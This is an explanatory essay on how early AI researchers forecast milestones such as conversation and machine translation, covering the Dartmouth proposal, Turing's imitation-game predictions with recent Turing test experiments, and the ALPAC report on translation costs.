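# How early AI researchers judged the steps to machines that could do human work

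## What early researchers tried to forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that would require intelligence if a person did them. It took shape in the decade after the first electronic computers ran, and its founders soon began to forecast its progress. Many of them had in mind human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual tasks an ordinary adult can. They also named milestones, which were specific abilities, such as translating a text or recognising the objects on a desk, that would count as steps towards machines able to do human work. They judged how hard each milestone would be and often predicted when it would be reached. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many published forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and puts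 the peak of enthusiasm about AI between 1956 and 1973.

A few groups made most of the forecasts. In Britain, the mathematician Alan Turing published a paper in 1950 on whether a digital computer could think. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked with the programmer Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute in California, and at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987) credits Newell and Simon with the first continuous work on AI, from 1954. Marvin Minsky led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). John McCarthy, who chose the name "artificial intelligence", began at Dartmouth College, joined Minsky at MIT and moved to Stanford University in the early 1960s. The Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory in nearby Menlo Park, built a mobile robot named Shakey. Donald Michie, who had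 worked with Turing, built a group in Edinburgh and organised workshops there on machine intelligence from 1965.

The American laboratories got their money largely from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, which opened a computing office in 1962. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, says ARPA gave researchers almost complete freedom. Researchers still had to apply for the money, and their grant proposals contain some of the best evidence of what they expected.

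### Symbols, search and micro-worlds

The founders mostly reasoned from experience with one kind of program, the symbolic program, which applies written rules to symbols that stand for things and facts. For example, such a program might have to stack three toy blocks into a tower with blue at the bottom, green in the middle and red on top. It stores the starting scene as the statements "blue is on red", "red is on the table" and "green is on the table". One rule lets it move a block with nothing on it to the table or onto another block with nothing on it. To make a move, the program replaces the statement about the block's old position with one about its new position.

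It still has to choose its moves. It could try every sequence until one builds the tower, which is quick with three blocks because they can stand in only 13 different arrangements. Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to examine fewer of the possible steps. A good rule here is to build from the bottom up: blue goes on the table, green on blue, and red on green, without any wasted moves.

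Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used "heuristic" for any method that improves problem solving, and he accepted that a useful one might sometimes fail. He thought such methods were unavoidable. Searching every path involves about 10⁴⁰ choices of move in checkers and about 10¹²⁰ in chess. He wrote that even a parallel computer made from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to do the chess calculation. The search grows exponentially with depth. If each step opens *b* possibilities, a search *d* steps deep has *b*ᵈ of them, so a program that handles a small problem well may fail to finish a slightly larger one.

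In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) drew a general hypothesis from two decades of this work. They proposed that a system that stores and manipulates symbols has everything general intelligence requires, and that any generally intelligent system will turn out on inspection to be such a system. They called this an empirical claim that could be false, but it explains much of the optimism. If it was true, a blocks program and a human-level machine differed in how much knowledge they contained and how well they searched, and researchers could close that gap through steady work. In a progress report from MIT in the early 1960s, Minsky wrote that only the amount of qualified effort available and the limits of existing machines held the field back.

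The table of blocks is a micro-world, a simplified setting for testing a program. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, compared such a setting to a fairyland, where almost every statement would be false if applied to the real world. Their showpiece was a program by a student, Terry Winograd. It took typed English orders and questions about simulated blocks, moved the blocks with a simulated arm, and could explain why it had moved one. Told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with several, it replied that it did not understand which one the operator meant. Alongside the demonstration, Minsky and Papert warned that the sample conversation used most of the program's vocabulary and that the program would do worse if the operator changed the subject.

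Many of the disputes over early forecasts are about how much one can infer about the real ability from success in a micro-world. Minsky and Papert themselves thought that programs did well by human standards on puzzles and games, but hardly approached a small child on tasks that needed some grasp of space, time or what people want. Yet they also believed that the equivalent of fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence to the real world. This was a forecast of difficulty rather than date, and they had no working prototype to base it on.

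### The Dartmouth proposal of 1955

The field's name and its first shared list of problems come from a grant application. On 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten people to Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, for two months in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture is about what is possible, and it gives no date or cost for such a machine.

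They then listed seven problems and said frankly how far each had got.

| Problem | What they wanted to work out | Where they thought it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic computers | How to write programs that make full use of existing machines | Programming is a bigger obstacle than speed or memory |
| Language | How a computer might reason by manipulating words under rules | No precise formulation, no worked examples |
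| Neuron nets | How to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts | Partial results; needs more theory |
| Size of a calculation | How to measure efficiency, so as to avoid trying every answer | Some partial results by Shannon and McCarthy |
| Self-improvement | How a machine could improve itself | A few schemes worth further study |
| Abstraction | How a machine could form abstractions from "sensory and other data" | Clear definitions for some types only |
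| Randomness and creativity | Whether guided randomness separates creative from merely competent thinking | An attractive but incomplete conjecture |

The Dartmouth proposal has entries for language, abstraction and self-improvement, but none for vision or movement. Only the phrase "sensory and other data" suggests that a machine might have to perceive anything. The individual research plans that McCarthy and colleagues attached go a little further. Minsky wanted a machine that would link its "motor abstractions" to its sensory ones, build a model of its surroundings and try out actions in the model before acting. He didn't mention a camera or an arm. He hoped to have the design nearly ready to program by the summer. Shannon observed that discussions of mechanised intelligence usually concerned proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He proposed to start with simple environments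 and move on to more complex ones.

The list's gap on seeing and moving turned out to matter. Twenty years later, Newell and Simon judged that programs had reached the level of competent amateurs at chess, some theorem proving, and many games and puzzles, and that a few performed like professionals. Programs that had to interpret a scene, understand speech or steer a robot were far below human level. Cooking, nursing, driving and building all depend on seeing and moving, so a list of problems for a machine meant to do human work should have given those abilities a good deal of room.

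The proposers' forecast about timing covered four broad aims, which they named before their list: to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these aims if a well-chosen group worked on them together for a summer. This was a bold forecast, but they did not promise to build a thinking machine by the end of the summer. Rochester was more cautious about his own topic, originality in machines. He thought that either of two approaches would probably succeed eventually, but he could not say "how many years or generations it would take".

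### Ability, cost and adoption

Forecasts about machines and work often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that a machine can do a task in the laboratory, on examples its builders chose. The second is that it does the task reliably and for less than a worker costs. The third is that employers buy the machine and reorganise their work around it. All three must be true for labour replacement, meaning that employers use machines for work they formerly paid people to do.

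A machine that can more or less do a job may still cost more than the worker it would replace, as an invented example shows. In 1965 an insurance company pays a clerk $2.50 an hour to code claim forms. The clerk codes 50 an hour, so each form costs 5 cents. A laboratory then demonstrates a program that codes nine forms in ten correctly. Computer time costs $100 an hour and the machine codes 4,000 forms an hour, so each form costs 2.5 cents, half the clerk's price. But nobody knows which forms are wrong, so a clerk has to check every one, at 100 an hour, which adds 2.5 cents a form. Recoding the wrong ones adds another half a cent on average. The total is 5.5 cents a form, half a cent more than the clerk alone, so the company is right to keep its clerks.

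Suppose the programmers improve it, so that it sets aside the one form in twenty that it would get wrong and codes the rest correctly. The clerk now handles only the forms set aside, at a quarter of a cent averaged over the whole pile, and the total cost falls to 2.75 cents a form, which is 2.25 cents less than having a clerk code every form. Conversion still costs $90,000 for programming, new stationery and retraining. A company with a million forms a year saves $22,500 a year and recovers that cost in four years, and the work of about ten clerks shrinks to half a clerk's. A company with 100,000 forms a year would need forty years to recover it, so it doesn't convert. A forecast that "machines will code insurance claims by 1970" could therefore be right about the laboratory and the large company in 1970 but wrong about the small one.

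A program can also save a company money without being anything like generally intelligent. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used a program called R1 to configure its customers' orders, and Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that it was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. By his reading, few experts at that time still discussed human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term prospect.

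### Questions to ask of a forecast

Five questions follow from this:

- What exactly did the forecaster say would happen?
- By what date?
- What could machines already do when the forecaster said it?
- If the thing happened, in what year?
- What became of the jobs that depend on the ability?

The Dartmouth proposal is a fair test case because it had a clear deadline, the end of the summer of 1956, and clear evidence, the partial results in the table. Its weakness is that it gave no test for "a significant advance". McCarthy recalled that the foundation granted $7,500 and that the money arrived only in December, after most people had made their summer plans. Participants came for short stays that did not all overlap, and there was "no real joint work". Only two teams had results from running programs. Newell, Simon and Shaw had one that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had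 one that learned to play checkers. McCarthy credits the summer with starting off a program that proved geometry theorems by 1959, and with an idea that he later built into the programming language Lisp. A generous judge could call those significant advances, but they came after the deadline and from people working separately, so the forecast missed on the proposal's own terms. Its only effect on employment was to create a few jobs in AI.

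Some forecasts fail the second question. Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", which sets no date by which the forecast could be proved wrong. The fifth question is usually the hardest, because employment in a trade rises and falls for many reasons besides new machines.

The quotations are also worth checking, because people repeat the bold ones and mostly leave out the cautious ones. In his 1961 survey, Minsky expected an era strongly influenced and possibly dominated by intelligent machines, but he declined to guess at the future beyond that. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, in a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, expected people and computers to work as partners for about 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

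Memories can also be wrong. McCarthy recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the proposal says $13,500, and he said he had not checked the documents. Errors of this kind can change whether a forecast is judged right or wrong. In 1960 Simon stated that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of any work a man can do. His statement is often dated 1965, the year of a reprint, which moves its deadline from 1980 to 1985, and it is usually quoted without his next sentences, on the jobs people would keep. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

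## Turing's forecast of a machine that converses like a person

In 1948, before anyone had used the phrase "artificial intelligence", Alan Turing was judging which abilities to try first in a machine. He wrote a report, "Intelligent Machinery", for the National Physical Laboratory in London, which had hired him to design a computer. He considered building a whole artificial person, with television cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands. He thought this was probably the sure way to get a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what a "brain" could do with almost no body, and he named five fields to try it in: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

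Turing ranked five tasks by how much contact with the outside world each would need. Games and cryptography needed very little, and translation and mathematics not much more. He wrote that learning a language would be the most impressive because it is the most human, but he thought it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by lifting things, which a machine with no arms cannot do. Turing was judging difficulty and gave no date, and he softened this judgement within two years.

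### The forecast of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. This is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. In most later versions, the interrogator simply has to tell a person from a machine.

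The questions could be about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes half a minute to add 34,957 to 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

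His forecast has five parts:

- In about fifty years, so around 2000, it would be possible to program a computer to play the game well.
- The computer would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits.
- The questioning would last five minutes.
- The interrogator would be an average one.
- That interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly.

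An interrogator who guesses blindly is right half the time, so one who is right 70 per cent of the time has a real but unreliable ability to tell. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is among the works that point out that this figure belongs to a separate prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark. Turing's standard required the machine to fool the interrogator as often as the man does, which is likely to be harder.

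Turing also believed that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his forecast, and he thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. He did offer an estimate of the storage a machine would need. Estimates for the brain ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he leaned towards the lower end. He believed that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, so he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000, some 6,000 times fewer. But he thought 10⁷ was already practicable and that machines were probably fast enough, so he saw the remaining problem as mainly one of programming.

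Turing was right about the storage, but in 2000 nobody had a program that could play the imitation game. His figure of 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes, about the working memory of an ordinary home computer that year.

### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing worked out what it would take to write the program by hand. He produced about a thousand binary digits of program a day. At that rate one person would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to write 10⁹ of them. Sixty people working every day for fifty years would write

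60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which is just enough, provided that "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He concluded that some faster method seemed desirable.

Present models are much larger. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from the American company Meta that was tested in the experiment described below, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. His sixty workers would need about 300,000 years to write them out, so writing such a model by hand would have been hopeless. Turing's 10⁹ digits may still have been enough for his test, since Meta built the model to do much more than hold a five-minute conversation.

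### The child machine

Turing proposed a faster method, which was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that little would need programming. He expected teaching it to take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He thought it should go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that fixes it.

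Part of the teaching would use reward signals, which make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishment signals, which make it less likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things this way, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. At one signal a second, day and night, conveying 10⁹ binary digits would take nearly 32 years. The machine therefore also needed an ordinary channel for instructions and facts, perhaps in a symbolic language.

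In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing worried less than he had in 1948 that a child machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education was possible as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions. At the end of the paper he suggested starting either with something abstract, such as chess, or by giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English. He didn't know which was right and wanted researchers to try both.

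Over the next two decades, the founders of AI mostly wrote rules by hand. The systems that later played the imitation game well are closer to Turing's child machine. A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, starts with a fairly general mechanism and adjusts its numbers until it predicts text well. Its makers then refine it with something like Turing's rewards. Turing also expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which is true of these models. But unlike a child, they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they gained much of their skill with language without the eyes and limbs that Turing had thought necessary in 1948.

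### Objections, and a longer estimate in 1952

The best-known objection of the time came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, he said, we could not be sure that other people think, but in practice we politely assume that they do. Examiners already used spoken examinations to find out whether a student understood something or had learned it parrot-fashion, and Turing thought that a machine able to defend its sonnet line by line should be judged the same way.

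The two men met in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC broadcast it on 14 and 23 January 1952, according to the archive record of the script, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). Turing described a slightly different test there, in which a jury questions a hidden witness that is sometimes a man and sometimes a machine. The jurors shouldn't be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. It may use tricks, such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes.

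In the transcript reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004), Newman said he would like to try making up some of the questions. He supposed it would be a long time before the machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years".

Jefferson distrusted short estimates. He recalled that people had been saying since Descartes that an artificial man was only three or four years off, or maybe fifty. People learn from almost any feature of their surroundings because their appetites and interests direct their attention, and Braithwaite doubted that a machine could do the same without something similar.

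In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses the 1952 remark to argue that Turing never predicted that a machine would pass by about 2000. She is right that his 1950 forecast stops short of predicting a pass. Still, the two dates are hard to reconcile fully, because the 1950 game didn't bar any questions either. In 1952 he may have been thinking of a tougher questioner, like Newman, or he may have become more cautious.

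### The claim of 2014

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called "Eugene Goostman" had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In five-minute conversations, it convinced ten of thirty judges (33 per cent) that it was human, which was above the organisers' pass mark of 30 per cent.

Proudfoot says flatly that the program did not pass Turing's test. The 30 per cent figure comes from inverting Turing's prediction, and fooling a third of the judges falls well short of doing as well as a person. Other critics objected that posing as a foreign teenager gave the program an excuse for bad English and gaps in knowledge. That objection is weaker than it looks, since Turing allowed tricks and, as Proudfoot notes, posing as a foreigner would be one of them.

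On the raw figures, the program fulfilled the 1950 forecast fourteen years late. But with only thirty judges, a result of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent, so it is uncertain whether the program met the forecast.

### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Several groups had tried large language models on a version that is easier for the machine, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is a person. In 2023 Jannai and colleagues ran an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players facing a machine identified it correctly 60 per cent of the time. The three-way version is harder because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person. In earlier three-way tests, interrogators picked out older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

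Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-way version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human and why. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

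The experimenters told all three language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who is interested in video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The persona doesn't know much about the world and doesn't pretend to. The software also delayed each message by roughly the time a person would take to read, think and type.

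The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%, and Turing's forecast requires at least 30%.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
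| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models passed by the usual standard, which is that interrogators do no better than chance. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is much firmer. Students judged LLaMa to be the human in 45% of 108 games, which isn't significantly below half, but a true rate of 40% could easily have produced that result. GPT-4.5 scored significantly above half in both groups, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. They could tell the two apart, in the sense that reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time, but they usually misidentified which was the human.

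GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with the persona as without it, and neither model passed among the students without it. Jones and Bergen address the objection that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions. They argue that ELIZA's successes also belong to its programmer, and that a model's makers could train the persona in permanently. Their answer seems fair, because the instructions shaped the models' manner but supplied none of their replies.

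Prolific workers chose ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, over a real person in 27% of games. That is only three points short of the 30% implied by Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Critics have long complained that human judges are too easily fooled, but some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Meeting the 1950 forecast is therefore a modest achievement, and the result that matters is being chosen as often as the real person.

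Five-minute games are arguably too short. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study, adds 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new Prolific workers. A typical conversation in these games had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the short ones. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it alongside LLaMa. Across the whole study, three systems reached at least 50%. Only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had done so in the short games, so the third must be GPT-5 in the long ones.

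Turing's two forecasts were therefore wrong in opposite directions. His forecast for about 2000 came true in the three-way game roughly 25 years late, on machines far bigger than he thought necessary. In 1952 he estimated that no machine would "stand any chance" before 2052, and if that phrase is taken literally, the date was more than 25 years too late. His jurors, like these interrogators, were not supposed to be experts.

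### What the interrogators looked for

Turing hoped that open questioning would let the interrogator probe almost any field of human activity. In Jones and Bergen's study, most interrogators made small talk, asking about daily life or personal details in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were usually the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Their verdicts were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, although Jones and Bergen caution that the people who tried this may have been better interrogators.

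Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. A machine in 1950 would have struggled to seem clever enough, but by 2025 it had to avoid seeming too clever. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than directly testing intelligence. A pass is good evidence that a model can follow a casual conversation and keep up a character for several minutes, but poor evidence about whether it can reason through a long problem or be trusted with a task, since hardly anyone asked it to do these things.

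Turing's forecast about opinion has held up less well than his forecast about the game. *RogueAI* (2026) describes language models as routinely passing the imitation game in casual settings, though few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. Turing expected people to start speaking of thinking machines at about the time machines could play the game. Many people now speak that way, but they can still expect to be contradicted.

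Harder versions of the test remain, such as whether a model can pass for a particular person among people who know that person. Wellyanto and colleagues gave a model ten years of an author's private messages and tested it against the author and the author's friends. Interrogators picked the model over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, but picked the real author over the model in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing.

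### Conversation as paid work

Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but his forecast was about the imitation game, not jobs. Jones and Bergen suggest that current models could stand in, undetected, for parts of jobs that consist of short conversations. Customer support is the obvious example, but a support worker has to know the product and fix the problem, and doesn't have to pass for human. The persona that won the imitation game, a teenager who gives five-word answers and doesn't know much, would be poorly suited to that work.

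A program can also change support work without replacing anyone in the conversation. Suppose it reads each chat and suggests replies, which the support worker can use, change or ignore, and workers who have it resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. The company would then need about 13 per cent fewer hours to resolve the same number of problems. It could employ fewer people, answer more customers or answer them sooner.

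## Machine translation: from the 1954 demonstration to the 1966 report

Translators were already paid by the word when the first computers ran, so machine translation was an early attempt to automate a whole occupation. In 1947 the American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested using computers to translate, and in July 1949 he sent a memorandum on the idea to some 200 acquaintances. In 1948 Turing had ranked translation among the tasks that would need little contact with the outside world. If he was right, a machine might learn to translate from dictionaries and grammars alone.

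### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. The story made the front pages the next day. Leon Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project at Georgetown University with the linguist Paul Garvin. Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

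Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a very small system with six rules and 250 vocabulary items, counting stems and endings separately. Each item carried code numbers that determined which rule the machine applied. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words the other way round. The code on *mayor* made the machine look back for a word with the code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the machine printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule chose between meanings. The Russian *o* can mean "about" or "of", and its code made the machine check an earlier word. If that word was *nauka* ("science"), the code on *nauka* selected "of", and the machine printed "science of".

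Such rules work only if a linguist has already given both words the right codes. Garvin (1967), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, explained that the team analysed a few translation problems and designed each rule to handle one variable. The team also chose the sentences, creating a linguistic micro-world of mostly short statements about organic chemistry. Of the 65 sentences that Hutchins lists, 51 use one of five verbs, as in "They obtain iron out of ore".

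Dostert forecast that electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three, years". He was more careful about the demonstration itself, calling it a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and saying that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with about 17 times its rules. The number of word pairs that might affect each other's meaning grows much faster, from about 31,000 to about 200 million, and although most of them don't matter, somebody has to find the ones that do.

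### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The five years ended in January 1959. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the field's prospects, then reviewed what researchers had achieved. Bar-Hillel (1960) cited an estimate that about 150 people in the United States had worked on machine translation in 1958, at a cost of some $1.5 million. No translation centre yet used computers for even part of the work. He blamed this partly on researchers insisting on fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning translation as good as a skilled human's with no human editing. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called such translation a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future.

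His argument starts from a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to choose between them, because the target language will almost certainly have a different word for each. Every competent reader chooses the playpen without hesitation.

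Weaver had suggested that looking at enough of the words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for intelligent readers. The story doesn't give the size of the toy box or of either kind of pen. Readers already know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen, but the computer lacks this information. He also gave the examples "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are nearby will give "pen" the same meaning in both and get one of them wrong.

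His colleagues always asked first why they shouldn't give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel accepted that one could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for how it would do so.

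He didn't know how often such sentences occur, and he admitted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they occur sometimes, a machine's output can match a qualified translator's only if a human corrects it, a step called post-editing. He wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation and work out how best to divide the job between person and machine.

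Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A Russian sentence of 20 words, with an average of two English renderings per word, might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 translations remain, and the job looks nearly done. He thought the last 20 per cent of the job would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few per cent could never be done.

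Bar-Hillel stated his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. He ruled out high-quality translation without human help "for the foreseeable future", but he also said that no "existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen" in the story. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that the quality of unaided machine translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach that of qualified human translators".

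Some of Bar-Hillel's colleagues largely agreed with him. Oettinger (1963) accepted the main outlines of his critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the inflated hopes. Claude Shannon thought that translation might need a new kind of computer. Victor Yngve of MIT, whose views appear in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), a review of the field for the American government, agreed that a machine would have to understand what it was translating and that this would be very difficult. But he did not accept Bar-Hillel's claim that machines could never acquire the necessary knowledge. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though he said it was "anybody's guess" how soon.

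### What the ALPAC committee measured

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began work in April 1964 for the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation, which were paying for the research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. The committee studied translation as a business and asked what a machine would have to improve on.

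The committee found no shortage of translators into English. One government translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The federal employment office in Washington had some 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee estimated that the United States had fewer than 5,000 translators, including part-time ones. Over ten years the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, while it spent roughly $13 million a year on translation itself.

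ALPAC judged quality partly from a test by the American Institutes for Research, in which people read the same Russian documents in different translations. The table compares how readers did with the Air Force's machine translations and with ordinary human ones.

| Subject and measure | Unedited machine output | Post-edited machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Physics: accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower |
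| Physics: reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Physics: comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences: accuracy | 16% lower | 5% lower |
| Earth sciences: reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Earth sciences: comprehension | 25% lower | 23% lower |

Editing hardly improved comprehension in the earth sciences. The committee also printed samples from four systems, and some of their errors were much cruder than Bar-Hillel's example. In a list of seeds that included wheat, peas and beans, one program gave "onion/bow" because the Russian word means both, although the neighbouring words would have been enough to choose the right meaning. The committee noted that the sentences from 1954 were more readable than the samples from ten years later. The Georgetown team had selected its sentences, while the newer systems translated an ordinary article on space biology.

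Machine translation wasn't faster either. The Air Force system took 109 days on average to deliver a document, or 44 days if it was urgent. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or 78 days for 10,000 words. The Air Force delays came from queues for editing and production, not from the computer.

Machine translation with editing cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for contractors. The government service with the 4,000 translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words. Even if the English were a third longer than the Russian, that would be only about $21 per 1,000 Russian words, and experts judged the service's translations better. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, it had to use post-editors, and the work took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

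ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, "and none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out.

### What it recommended, and how good its case was

The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without demanding practical results. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centres. In one of the most direct criticisms of micro-worlds from those years, he argued for large-scale work because "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past".

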